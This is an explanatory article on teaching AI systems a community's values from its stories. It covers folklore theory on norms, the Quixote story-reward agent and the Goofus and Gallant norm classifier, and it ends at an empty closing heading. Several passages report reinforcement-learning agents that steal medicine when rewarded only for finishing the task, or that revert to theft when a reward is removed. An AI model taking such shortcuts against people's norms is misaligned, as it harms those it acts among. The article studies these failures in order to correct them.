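# Learning a Community's Values from Its Traditional Stories

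## What learning a community's values from its stories involves

Several computer scientists have proposed that a machine could learn what a community values by reading its stories. Nobody has managed to write down every rule that people in a society follow, but almost every society tells stories, and adults use many of them to teach children how to behave. The proposal depends on whether an outsider can learn the norms people actually live by from their myths, folktales and fables, or whether these texts mainly preserve ideals, outdated customs and rules that the community itself disputes. Folklorists and anthropologists have argued about this for much longer than computer scientists have.

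A story from the Khoekhoe people of southern Africa illustrates the difficulty. In the version in Microfables' *jackal and fish wagon* (2021), Jackal smells fish, sees a loaded wagon coming and lies down in the road as if dead. The driver, pleased to have found a fur for his wife, throws him on top of the load. Jackal quietly drops the fish off the wagon one by one, jumps down, gathers them up and has a feast at home. The driver gets home without the fish or the fur.

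Nobody catches or scolds Jackal. A reader who knew only this story could decide that the Khoekhoe thought theft acceptable, admired cleverness, or disliked the wagon drivers. The Khoekhoe may also have just found the story funny.

### Values, norms and ideals

A value is something that people hold to be good or worth pursuing, such as generosity. A norm is narrower. It is a shared rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as rules that specify what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for different members of a group in different situations. Two villages can value generosity equally and still have different norms about who must share meat with whom.

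In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold two expectations. A person has an empirical expectation when she believes that enough people in her group follow the rule. She has a normative expectation when she believes that enough of them think she ought to follow it and may punish her if she doesn't. If she loses either expectation, she loses her reason to comply. Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from moral norms, which people regard as unconditional. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but nobody accepts that kind of excuse for murder.

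The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a large group of thieves moving into a strictly honest community. After a while the residents stop expecting honesty from anyone, see no reason to be honest themselves, and the norm probably disappears. They could still praise honesty for years and tell their children stories about honest woodcutters. Honesty would then be a professed ideal, which a community praises whether or not its members practise or enforce it, rather than an operative norm, which they now follow, expect of others and enforce. A learner that inferred an operative norm of honesty from the woodcutter stories would be wrong, and could not discover the mistake from the stories alone.

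Bicchieri describes a group in which everyone follows a rule and believes the others approve of it, although most members privately dislike it. The rule survives because nobody dares say so. She predicts that when private opinion conflicts with normative expectations, people will act on the expectations. In support, she cites studies in which people's personal beliefs about honesty, typically acquired in childhood, tended not to correlate with their behavior. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn norms from nursery tales, since a tale might shape those personal beliefs without changing how people act.

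Watching people would not always reveal a community's values either. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik of Uganda hunted alone so that they would not have to share their catch. An observer would have seen very little sharing. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the hunters' behaviour makes sense only if the norm of sharing was still in force and they were avoiding it.

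### Motifs, types, variants and genres

Folklorists describe stories in terms of motifs, tale types and variants. A motif is a recurring image or episode, such as an animal that plays dead, and scholars have compiled large indexes of them. A tale type is a recurring whole plot, numbered in the Aarne-Thompson-Uther (ATU) catalogue. A variant is one recorded telling of a tale type. Jackal's theft belongs to ATU type 1, and in some variants a bear hears of the trick, tries it himself and dies. So some tellings of the same type include a punishment and others don't, and the punishment falls on the imitator while the original thief keeps his fish.

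Genre matters because it affects how seriously tellers and listeners take a story. A myth is a sacred story that its tellers believe, usually about how the world or its institutions began. A legend is a story about the past that people tell as fact. A folktale is a traditional story that people tell as fiction. A fable is a short tale, often about animals, that makes a moral point. These definitions are rough, and communities classify stories differently. The American anthropologist William Bascom, in *Four Functions of Folklore* (1954), notes that the Dakota separated "true" tales from "lying" ones, while the northern Ojibwa had no category of fiction at all. He complains that many collectors never asked whether the people who told a story believed it.

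Even a story that seems to explain its own point may mislead. Tales often end by explaining some feature of an animal or a landscape, but Stith Thompson's *The Folktale* warns that tellers frequently add these explanations just to give a story an interesting ending.

### How a machine would learn from stories

Value learning means inferring from data what an artificial agent should aim at or avoid, instead of specifying it by hand. The data usually come from people who demonstrate a task or state their preferences. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) list the drawbacks of demonstrations: they take a long time to collect, lessons from them do not transfer easily to new situations, and it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. Stories, by contrast, include many characters who do things they should not.

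Researchers have used stories for value learning in three main ways. One is to compute a reward signal, the number a learning agent receives after an action and is trained to increase. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed rewarding the agent for behaving as people in stories do.

Another way to learn values from stories is to train a classifier, a program that labels a described act acceptable or unacceptable. Frazier and colleagues trained theirs on an American children's comic strip. Such a classifier can serve as a normative prior, meaning it biases another system toward acceptable conduct. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot in a post office. The robot earns a reward for each form it stamps but none for helping a customer. A separate reward, based on the classifier's judgement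 of each action, gives it an incentive to help.

The remaining method is to take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further, either on stories or on a classifier's ratings of its output. Al Nahian and colleagues mention later work that applied the comic-strip classifier to GPT-2, which then produced less text about unacceptable behaviour.

All of this requires someone or something to decide whether the community approves of what a character does. That is easy in the comic strip, because one boy always behaves well and the other always behaves badly. Traditional tales rarely have such clear labels. Frazier and colleagues suggest that protagonists often exemplify the virtues a society idealizes, while antagonists regularly break its norms. That is probably a fair rule of thumb for children's literature, but applying it to Jackal would make stealing fish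 a virtue, because he is the protagonist.

### Why a tale is ambiguous evidence

People tell stories about acts that they would never tolerate. Bascom's stock example is Old Man Coyote, the trickster of the American Plains, who has intercourse with his mother-in-law in numerous tales. People laughed at this, but they were strictly required to avoid their own mothers-in-law. In the sixth century BC, the Greek philosopher Xenophanes complained that people credited the gods with the worst crimes of mortals.

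Ashanti storytellers in West Africa signalled that a tale was separate from everyday life by opening with a formula, which Bascom quotes from the ethnographer R. S. Rattray: "We do not really mean, we do not really mean". During one performance, an actor played an old man covered with yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, and Rattray suggested to his neighbour that it was unkind to laugh. The neighbour agreed that nobody might do so in everyday life, but said that during storytelling people could laugh at such things, and at cheating priests and rascally chiefs. He thought this was good for everyone. A learner who had a transcript of that evening but did not know the formula would wrongly conclude that the Ashanti accepted laughing at the sick in everyday life.

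Some tales do match a community's norms. The anthropologist Morris Opler began as a sceptic but came to think the myths of the Jicarilla Apache were a "surprisingly accurate guide" to their culture. Jicarilla adults would ask someone who misbehaved, "Did you have no grandparent to tell you the stories?" Bascom thinks folklore both presses people to conform and gives them an approved outlet for what conformity denies them. If he is right, any large collection will contain some stories that reflect the norms and others that depart from them, and a reader will often need outside knowledge to tell which are which.

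A few other things can make it hard to infer a community's norms from a tale. The tale may be idealized. Chaga adults in East Africa told children fables to instil diligence and respect for parents, which is good evidence of what the adults wanted and weaker evidence of what they did. The tale may also be out of date. Characters in Zuni tales still climbed into houses through the roof decades after doors had become common. Or the community may be divided. An Ashanti slave could expose a bad master, and a subject could expose a wicked chief, by working the affair into a story without using names. It is unclear whether a machine would learn the slave's norms or the master's from such a story.

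The Jackal story may well be borrowed. Ashliman's *Playing Dead* (2000) sets a European version with Reynard the fox beside versions and related stories from Scotland, Lapland, Palestine, India and African-American tradition. In the South African version, published by SurLaLune Fairy Tales as *The Jackal and the Wolf*, Jackal lives "on the borders of the colony" and the wagon is coming back from the seaside. A Khoekhoe teller could well have heard the plot from European settlers and replaced the fox with a jackal. A borrowed tale still has some value as evidence, because people choose which borrowed stories to keep, but its plot may owe nothing to Khoekhoe ideas about theft.

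The collector, meaning whoever recorded, selected, translated or edited the tale, also shapes it. Microfables retold the story from an 1864 book by Wilhelm Bleek, who had taken it from the explorer James Alexander's account of his expedition into the African interior. Bleek's title, *Reynard the Fox in South Africa*, presented the stories to Europeans as relatives of their own. Any of these men could have dropped a closing remark in which somebody condemned Jackal, and a reader can't tell from the modern text whether one did.

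### Putting the inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where each of these difficulties enters:

P(norm | tales) ∝ P(tales | norm, genre, age, teller, collector) × P(norm)

The term on the left is the probability that a community has a certain norm, given its tales. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability of finding such tales if the community did have the norm, taking into account their kind and age, who told them and who wrote them down. The last term is the probability that the community has the norm before considering the tales.

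As an invented example, a collection from a community that tolerates theft might include a tale like Jackal's with probability 0.5, and a collection from a community that condemns theft but enjoys it in fiction might include one with probability 0.4. Finding the tale would then multiply the odds in favour of tolerance by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. A learner who started out 20 percent confident that the community tolerates theft (odds of 1 to 4) would end up about 24 percent confident, so the tale would be only weak evidence.

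Ten independent tales of the same strength would multiply the odds by 1.25 to the tenth power, about 9.3, and raise the learner's probability from 20 to 70 percent. But ten variants of the fish theft are not independent. If they all descend from one popular plot, they provide little more evidence than a single tale, and a program that counts each text as new evidence will become overconfident.

A story in which the hero breaks a rule can also be evidence that the community has that rule. Of the four related peoples Opler studied, only the Lipan Apache had no rule of avoiding the mother-in-law. The Lipan also didn't tell the episode in which Coyote breaks this rule, while the Jicarilla, from the same language family, did. The joke may work only where the rule exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of hearing the tale is 0.3 in a community with the rule and 0.05 in one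 without it. Hearing the tale would then multiply the odds that the community has the rule by six. This comparison is too small to prove much, but it shows why a learner can't assume that a community approves of what the hero does.

The norms the learner considers should include ones that apply only in certain situations, since Bicchieri's fuller definition ties a norm to a type of situation. "Do not steal from neighbours, but a stranger's wagon is fair game" fits Jackal's story at least as well as a norm that tolerates all theft. A program can also give the right answer from P(norm) alone. Most communities presumably have some rule against stealing from one another, so a program that always answers "theft is wrong" will usually be right without having learned anything from the tales. To show that the stories contributed anything, researchers need to test the program on norms that differ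 between communities.

### Four questions for any such study

Anyone who claims to have recovered norms from stories should be able to say whose stories they used, what genre and period the stories come from, and who collected them. They should also be able to say what they extracted, such as a count of motifs, a one-line moral, or a label of "acceptable" on a single sentence. These are different things, and none of them is yet a norm.

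The independent check is evidence about the community's norms that does not come from its stories, such as a survey, observed conduct or the judgement of members. The best checks would distinguish Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation, and experimenters know how to measure the normative kind. In a 2013 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Krupka and Weber had people rate how socially appropriate various actions were, and rewarded them for matching the most common answer. The reward gave participants a reason to report what they thought others would say instead of their own opinion.

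The last step is to consider which explanations remain after the check. Suppose a collection full of successful tricksters does come from a place where people report little trust in one another. The tales may reflect a norm, but they may also have come from neighbours who live under similar conditions. A collector may have liked tricksters, or a third factor, such as poverty, may have produced both the stories and the distrust.

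## Quixote: rewards computed from crowd-written stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, were the first to state the proposal clearly, in a February 2016 workshop paper, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*. They hypothesized that an AI able to read and understand stories could learn the values "tacitly held by the culture from which the stories originate". The paper also described Quixote, a program that converted stories into rewards. The hypothesis covers any culture's stories, but Quixote handled only short, literal accounts of one situation at a time.

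Riedl (2016) set out the reasoning in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*. He wanted to instil norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers, which he called machine enculturation. He proposed using each society's collected fiction in place of a user manual for humanity. He would treat characters' actions as demonstrations of appropriate behaviour, and he described protagonists as enacting the values of their culture. One of his examples was George Washington confessing that he had chopped down a cherry tree. A biographer almost certainly made that incident up, and like the stories about honest woodcutters, the tale is mainly evidence of a professed ideal.

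### From stories to a plot graph

Quixote relied on an earlier program called Scheherazade, which Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl introduced in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*. Scheherazade built its description of the fictional world from examples that people wrote for pay, whereas older story generators needed someone to write that description by hand.

The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how they thought a bank robbery would take place. The workers had to use two characters, John the robber and Sally the teller, and write simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. They wrote 60 stories. In one, John shows Sally his gun, takes the money and leaves. Sally then calls the police, and John is convicted.

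Scheherazade then grouped sentences with similar meanings. Each group became an event, and the program threw away any sentence that fitted no group. Next it compared the events two at a time. If the stories showed that one event had to come before another, it recorded an ordering constraint. If two events never belonged in the same story, it recorded an exclusion. The result is a plot graph, which Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, write as

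G = ⟨E, P, M⟩

where E is the set of events, P the ordering constraints and M the exclusions. Some graphs also mark certain events as optional. A graph describes far more stories than the workers wrote. The 60 robbery stories yielded about 350,000 plots, most of them small variations in the order of events.

According to DARPA (2013), the US defence research agency that helped fund the work, Scheherazade could handle any topic for which people generally agree on the main events. That condition holds for errands but not for norms that a community disputes. The program also had no way to record that one version of events belonged to the masters and another to the slaves.

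### From the graph to a reward

Quixote expanded the graph into a tree in which every path from the root to a leaf is one complete story. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error what actions bring the most reward, kept track of its place in this tree as it moved around a simulated world. Otherwise, it could have kept collecting the reward for entering the bank by repeatedly leaving and going back in.

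An action earned a reward if it moved the agent to the next event on some branch. The size of the reward depended on how common the event was:

reward for event e = base × (share of the stories that contain e)

The agent lost one point for every other action. The researchers picked the base value by hand and knew of no general method for choosing it. They reasoned that storytellers would mention an event more often if it mattered more to the outcome. The formula therefore uses frequency in stories as a measure of importance and has no term for approval.

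### The pharmacy experiment

Harrison and Riedl tested the method in Pharmacy World, a grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home medicine, preferably a strong drug that required a prescription. A medical examination did not lead to a prescription a quarter of the time. The agent could buy the medicine or steal it, and stealing took fewer actions. An agent rewarded only for bringing the medicine home would therefore tend to steal it.

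After 200,000 rounds of practice with the story reward, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drug and went home. If the first examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after visiting the bank. If both failed, it bought the weak drug. It did not steal in any of these cases.

Harrison and Riedl drew the pharmacy plot graph by hand and used it to generate the 213 stories from which the reward was computed, so no crowd worker contributed to this result. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), describes a robot waiting patiently in line. The plot graph in *Towards Learning From Stories* contains no such event, so the agent did not learn to queue.

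In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl showed replays of the agent to 83 people online and asked which of two agents behaved more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing home drugs, people chose the Quixote agent 74 times and the other agent 20 times, and called the rest a tie. In 91 comparisons with an agent modelled on human players, they chose Quixote 14 times and the human model 42 times. The human players kept trying for a prescription before going to the bank, while Quixote switched between the two tasks to save steps. This was the closest the project came to an independent check, but it measured resemblance to people in general and did not test whether the behaviour was right or matched the norms of any particular community.

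Another test in the same paper shows more about what the agent had learned. The researchers deleted single events from the story tree and retrained the agent. Most deletions did no harm, but when they deleted the event for withdrawing money, buying the strong drug or buying the weak drug, the agent went back to stealing.

The arithmetic explains why. If every story includes the purchase, buying earns the full base value of 10. Asking the pharmacist earns −1, so the honest route totals 9, while stealing earns −1. Without the reward for buying, the honest route totals −2, and stealing scores higher because it still earns −1. The agent had learned that buying brought a higher reward, but not that theft was wrong, since stealing carried the same penalty as a wasted step to the left.

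### The bank robbery

Harrison and Riedl (2016) eventually ran Quixote on the crowd's robbery stories in *Learning From Stories*. They built a simulated bank in which the program chose the actions of John, Sally and the police, with 97 possible actions in all. When they rewarded it for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When they rewarded it for John's escape with the money, John walked in, emptied the cash register and left without dealing with anyone. When they used the story reward, the characters acted out a robbery that matched one of the plots.

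The authors reasonably counted this as a success, since they wanted believable characters for games. But it is awkward for value learning, because the method reproduced what the storytellers expected to happen. It produced an honest customer from pharmacy stories and an armed robber from robbery stories. In Bicchieri's terms, the workers had supplied empirical expectations. They expected a bank robber to show a gun, though presumably none thought he should.

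The experiment also shows that Quixote can easily lose a punishment when it matches story events to available actions. It compared the words describing the events and actions, and deleted events that matched nothing. At the strictest matching threshold, it found no match for the police, so the learned robbery did not include them. At the loosest, it matched so many events to the wrong action that John repeatedly showed Sally his gun.

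The researchers commissioned all of the stories, each describing a stock situation. They took none from a traditional corpus and never compared two cultures. Riedl explained in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that AI could not yet truly understand novels and films, which he called "very, very complicated artifacts", so his team asked people for simple stories that were more like explanations.

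### A hero who steals

The published versions of Quixote reward any action that advances the plot and do not identify a protagonist. Georgia Tech's announcement, however, described the method as rewarding the agent whenever it acts like the protagonist. That rule fairly describes Riedl's longer-term plan, and a thought experiment shows what it would do with a traditional tale.

In ATU 328, the tale type best known in English as *Jack and the Beanstalk*, a boy steals an ogre's treasure. Suppose that Quixote could process a hundred tellings from one community, using the pharmacy reward with its base of 10. (The numbers are invented, and Riedl and Harrison did not try this.) The boy takes the gold in all hundred, so the theft earns 10. The ogre's wife hides him in sixty, which earns 6. In twenty, somebody explains that the ogre had robbed the boy's father, as a fairy does in some printed versions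 of *Jack*. That explanation would earn 2 at most and probably nothing, because it matches no action the agent can take. The reward would therefore give the agent a strong incentive to rob someone who is asleep, but would leave out the reason that may have made the robbery acceptable to listeners.

The agent would not necessarily steal everywhere, because the tree rewards the theft only at that point in the plot. It would steal only where its surroundings seemed to match the ogre's house, so its behavior depends on how accurately the story is matched to its surroundings. When Harrison and colleagues let a program match events to actions in Pharmacy World, it linked "Buy Strong Drugs" both to purchasing the drugs and to picking them up, and the agent stole them unless the reward for purchasing was high enough. A program that makes this mistake can't be relied on to distinguish a pharmacist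 from an ogre.

### Do many stories average out?

Riedl answered this kind of worry in Science Friday's radio interview *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016). The host, Ira Flatow, said that a machine that watched television would think life was all shooting. Riedl replied that learning systems pick up whatever they see most often, and that antiheroes make up a small minority of what a society produces. In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, he also opposed leaving out antihero stories. He argued that a curator who did so would be claiming to know better than society what is right, and that more examples could help a machine find the average behaviour.

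He may be right about the whole output of a modern society, though he never tested it. The argument looks weak for traditional tales. A hundred tellings of ATU 328 are not independent, just as the variants of the fish theft are not, and the boy steals in all of them. Other tale types would help only if their heroes usually got things honestly.

Riedl's own position paper gives a reason to doubt that they do. He observes that stories interesting enough to tell are in a sense all outliers, and that a news report of a bank robbery leaves out whatever is common to all bank robberies. People buy things far more often than they steal them, but hardly anyone tells a tale about an uneventful purchase. If heroes acquire something valuable in fifty tales and steal it in thirty of them, theft is the usual method in the tales, even if the community is honest.

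To get around this, Riedl suggested that when a story highlights an unexpected event, a reader may infer that the opposite is normal. The Jicarilla joke about Coyote and his mother-in-law works this way. But that inference conflicts with a formula that rewards frequent events, and a learner would have to know which of the two to apply to each tale.

Riedl's second answer in the same radio interview was that villains get their just deserts, so a machine should be able to learn that some behaviour leads to bad outcomes. ATU 328 partly supports this. In many tellings the ogre eats people and ends up dead, but the same ending also leaves the thief rich and the owner of the treasure dead. A learner that identifies villains by who suffers would also count the driver who lost his fish to Jackal as a villain. Quixote itself had no villains or other negative examples to learn from, only a fixed one-point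 penalty for leaving the plot.

A better defence of the tale is that, like Jackal's, it may carry a limited norm that one may rob an ogre but not a neighbour. But the learner would still need to find out from some other source whom the community regards as an ogre.

### Criticism and later work

The literary scholar John Mullan argued against the protagonist rule in the Gulf News article *We need robots to have morals. Could Shakespeare and Austen help?*. He listed novels whose central characters nobody should copy, including *Lolita* and *The Talented Mr Ripley*, and added that a book can be morally instructive without containing anyone worth imitating. He noted that a robot would learn from Victorian novels that a "fallen" woman must die, become a prostitute or emigrate to Australia. He also enjoyed the name Quixote, since Cervantes' hero gets into trouble by believing that the world is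 as his books describe it. Mullan's examples are all literary, but his objection applies at least as well to the tricksters in traditional stories.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) objected that stories may lack the detail needed for sophisticated behaviour such as driving a car. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told Vice that the approach seemed very sensible, but he called the choice of stories a political question because somebody makes judgements at every stage of building such a system.

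Riedl had moved some way toward Moreno's view by August 2017. According to the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), he told a workshop that different cultures would need different agents and that someone would have to decide what the AI reads. He also called single-topic story collections a bottleneck because they are hard to assemble, and thought that learning values from stories on the internet would require deep learning.

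His group later dropped the plot graph, first replacing it with the comic-strip classifier that Frazier and colleagues trained. In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) still derived the reward from a story, but without a plot graph or that classifier. Their program represents both the agent's surroundings and the world of an example story as networks of facts, and rewards the agent for making its surroundings more like the story's world. The agent still imitates whatever example it receives, so somebody has to choose a good one.

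Large language models have since made Quixote's techniques obsolete. A current model can describe how to collect a prescription, including waiting in line, without anyone commissioning stories about it, because its training text already covers such routines. It can also read a complete folktale, which Scheherazade could not. Developers shape a model's conduct mainly through further training on examples, human ratings and written principles.

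## Goofus and Gallant: a norm classifier trained on a comic strip

Quixote learned from stories that people wrote on request, and it had no examples of bad conduct. Frazier and colleagues, who included both of Quixote's designers, found examples of both good and bad conduct in *Goofus and Gallant*, an American comic strip that has run since the 1940s, mostly in the children's magazine *Highlights*. Each strip puts two boys in the same everyday situation. Gallant always does the proper thing and Goofus never does, so readers can tell whether an act is meant to be proper by which boy does it.

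The researchers took 1,387 sentences from the strips. They labelled everything Gallant did "normative", meaning in line with society's norms, and everything Goofus did "non-normative". They then replaced the names with pronouns so that a classifier could not rely on them. They trained several classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best was BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. It labelled 61.4 percent of the test sentences correctly before training on the strip and 90.8 percent afterwards. Twenty people given the same task labelled 81.8 percent correctly.

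### Why the model beat the people

The correct labels came from the strip itself, and BERT was trained on nearly 700 of its sentences, while the raters presumably had only their general sense of how people behave. BERT's score therefore does not mean that it can judge American manners better than Americans can.

Frazier and colleagues also asked the raters a slightly different question: whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. In Bicchieri's terms, that is a question about empirical expectations. A rater could agree with the magazine that a boy shouldn't leave his wet towel on the floor and still give the "wrong" answer, because the behaviour is unsurprising.

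Repetition may have helped the model too. Jacobs (2023), in *Goofus and Gallant break the bad-good binary*, cites the journalist Julie Beck's observation that Goofus is greedy every December while Gallant enjoys giving. If the strip teaches the same lessons every year, many test sentences will closely resemble training sentences. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, report results that give some reason to suspect this. A BERT classifier trained on 832 sentences from the full collection reached 94 percent, but one trained on 655 sentences from the illustrated strips reached only 73 percent. That is a large drop for 177 fewer sentences, which suggests the high score depends a good deal on which sentences are used for training and testing.

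The classifier had at least learned to do more than recognise cheerful wording. In the same paper, a standard program for detecting positive and negative sentiment classified only 62 percent of the strip's sentences correctly.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison between models and people, because its answer key came from the community. The study used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various acts are, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. But the researchers asked the model to predict an average and the participants to give their own opinions, so a participant with unusual views would miss the average even if they knew it. The researchers reply that people rating appropriateness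 are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is, which seems mostly right. GPT-4.5 still made some odd mistakes, such as putting the acceptability of reading in church nearly four points too low on a ten-point scale.

A label of "normative" also leaves unclear which norm an act follows. When Gallant studies before watching television, he could be showing responsibility or obedience. In 2025 Al Nahian and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose from a list of 27 principles the ones at stake in each of 400 panels. The strip makes clear which boy behaved well, but the workers still disagreed about the principles. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same task, and it picked two principles for each panel. Human reviewers accepted at least one of them 93 percent of the time, but both only 61 percent of the time.

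### Removing what was outdated or disputed

Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because the standards of good behaviour in the strip had changed since the 1940s. To test whether the classifier worked on other kinds of stories, they used *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and fans' plot summaries of science fiction such as *Doctor Who* and *Star Wars*. Neither came with labels, so for each item they asked five people whether the conduct was normative. They discarded a *Plotto* item if more than one of the five dissented, and a science fiction item if anyone did.

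| Corpus | Items at the start | After the researchers' selection | After dropping disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus and Gallant*, 1995–2017 | 1,387 | 1,387 | no vote needed |
| *Plotto* | 1,462 | 900 | 555 |
| Science fiction summaries | 4,592 | 800 | 445 |

The researchers mostly selected sentences from the science fiction summaries in which a character does something. They removed 562 plots from *Plotto*, or 38 percent of the book, because of racist or misogynistic content.

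These are sensible ways to get a clean test set, but they remove the outdated attitudes that make old stories hard to learn from. To throw out the 562 plots, the researchers had to know already that Americans no longer accepted the plots' assumptions. They could also date every strip. An outsider with folktales from an unfamiliar community would have neither advantage, and would be reading the tales to find out which attitudes the community still holds.

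The votes removed another 345 plots and 355 science fiction events, so the classifier was given only the cases on which people mostly agreed, which are probably the easier ones. People sometimes disagree about an act because the sentence describing it is badly written, but sometimes because their community disagrees about it. The rule for *Plotto* was also fairly loose. If five people answered by tossing coins, at least four answers would match 37.5 percent of the time, and 62 percent of the plots passed, so some of the apparent consensus may be luck. The science fiction rule was much stricter, since coin tosses would satisfy it only 6 percent of the time.

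### Did the classifier transfer?

Without any further training, the best classifier trained on the strip reached an accuracy of 0.741 on *Plotto*. Frazier and colleagues considered this kind of transfer adequate. Whether 0.741 is adequate depends on how many of the plots belonged to each class, because a program can score well on a test where one class is much larger by always giving the more common answer.

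The reported precision and recall make it possible to work this out. Precision is the share of the items a classifier assigns to a class that really belong there. Recall is the share of the items in that class that it finds. All the reported figures fit a test set of 278 plots, about half of the 555, divided like this:

| | Classifier chose the smaller class | Classifier chose the larger class |
|---|---|---|
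| Item was in the smaller class | 38 | 33 |
| Item was in the larger class | 39 | 168 |

The calculation goes as follows:

precision = 38 / (38 + 39) ≈ 0.49

recall = 38 / (38 + 33) ≈ 0.54

accuracy = (38 + 168) / 278 ≈ 0.741

share of items in the smaller class = (38 + 33) / 278 ≈ 0.26

accuracy of always guessing the larger class = (39 + 168) / 278 ≈ 0.745

A program that ignored the text completely would therefore have scored very slightly higher than the classifier.

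The Matthews correlation coefficient is a better measure here because it gives no credit for guessing the common answer. It takes all four cells of the table into account. It equals 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one whose answers have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (38 × 168 − 39 × 33) / √(77 × 71 × 201 × 207) ≈ 0.338

The numbers under the square root are the table's row and column totals. If a program always guesses the larger class, the numerator is zero, and its score is set to zero by convention. When the classifier put a plot in the smaller class, it was right about half the time, compared with 26 percent for a random pick, so it had carried over something it learned from the strip. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show that this signal is real but modest.

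The paper also reports a Matthews correlation of 0.277 for the human raters of *Goofus and Gallant*. This is probably an error, because their accuracy, precision and recall imply a value of about 0.65.

The smaller class in *Plotto* is probably good conduct, since its plots depend on conflict. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 to imitate *Plotto*, and people judged 73 percent of the model's sentences non-normative. The researchers then used the classifier to penalise GPT-2 for such sentences, which reduced the figure to 53 percent.

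By then the researchers had trained the classifier further on human-labelled examples from *Plotto* and the science fiction summaries, and it labelled almost 90 percent of sentences from both correctly. On a collection of short stories about ordinary life, the strip's classifier did so poorly that Peng and colleagues collected new labels and trained a separate one. This is a little surprising, since the events in these stories, such as jogging and taking tests, are much closer to the strip's subject matter than spaceships are. One reason may be that, as the paper notes, such mundane events usually have no strong connection with norms.

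### Steering an agent with the classifier

In 2021, Al Nahian and colleagues tested whether the classifier could influence an agent's behavior. They built three small text worlds in which the agent picks from a list of commands. In Playground World, the agent can help or annoy its teammates while it gets ready for a game. In Superhero World, it has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter than the peaceful one. Clerk World is set in a post office, where each time the agent helps someone, it loses a chance to earn a reward by stamping one of its forms.

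The agents learned by an actor-critic method. One network, the actor, scores the available actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward they will bring. The classifier read a sentence describing each action and produced two scores, which can be written N for normative and B for non-normative. The researchers compared three ways of using them:

GG-pos: reward = task reward × N

GG-mix: reward = task reward × (N − B)

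GG-shaped: adjusted action score = actor's score × (N − B)

GG-shaped uses policy shaping, which changes the agent's preferences at the moment of choice and leaves the reward unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the actor scores stamping a form at 2 and helping a customer at 1, and that N − B is 0.5 for stamping and 1.5 for helping. Multiplying gives adjusted scores of 1 and 1.5. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the chance of helping rises from 27 to 62 percent. The formula has a flaw, because multiplying a negative score by a large approval makes the action less likely.

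All the agents completed the tasks in Playground World and Superhero World. In Superhero World the ordinary agent learned to prefer violence, while GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful route almost every time and GG-shaped took it more often than not. In Clerk World only GG-shaped helped people much, and it earned about 40 percent of the best task score. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly helped anyone. The authors suggest that the extra reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler explanation, based on the formulas, is that an action with no task reward still earns zero after multiplication, however kind it is. But this can't fully explain the result, because GG-pos took plenty of optional actions in Playground World.

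These results provide less evidence about norms than they seem to. In Playground World and Clerk World, the researchers counted an action as normative if the task did not require it and it did not make the task fail. Taken literally, that definition includes annoying a teammate. The researchers also did not ask people whether the agents behaved acceptably.

The paper also lists the classifier's average scores for 36 actions, and they are not reassuring:

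| Action | Normative score | Non-normative score |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Prompt robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

On average the classifier rated mocking people as acceptable and rated shooting the robbers slightly higher than talking them into surrender. It gave its lowest rating to walking south. The ratings depended partly on wording. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, to keep the researchers from biasing the wording, and the classifier sometimes reversed its rating from one description to another. When the researchers trained GG-mix on each set of descriptions separately, it tended to take the peaceful route with two of them and mixed peaceful and violent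 actions with the third. Folktales would make this problem worse because each teller and translator describes the same deed in different words.

### Whose values?

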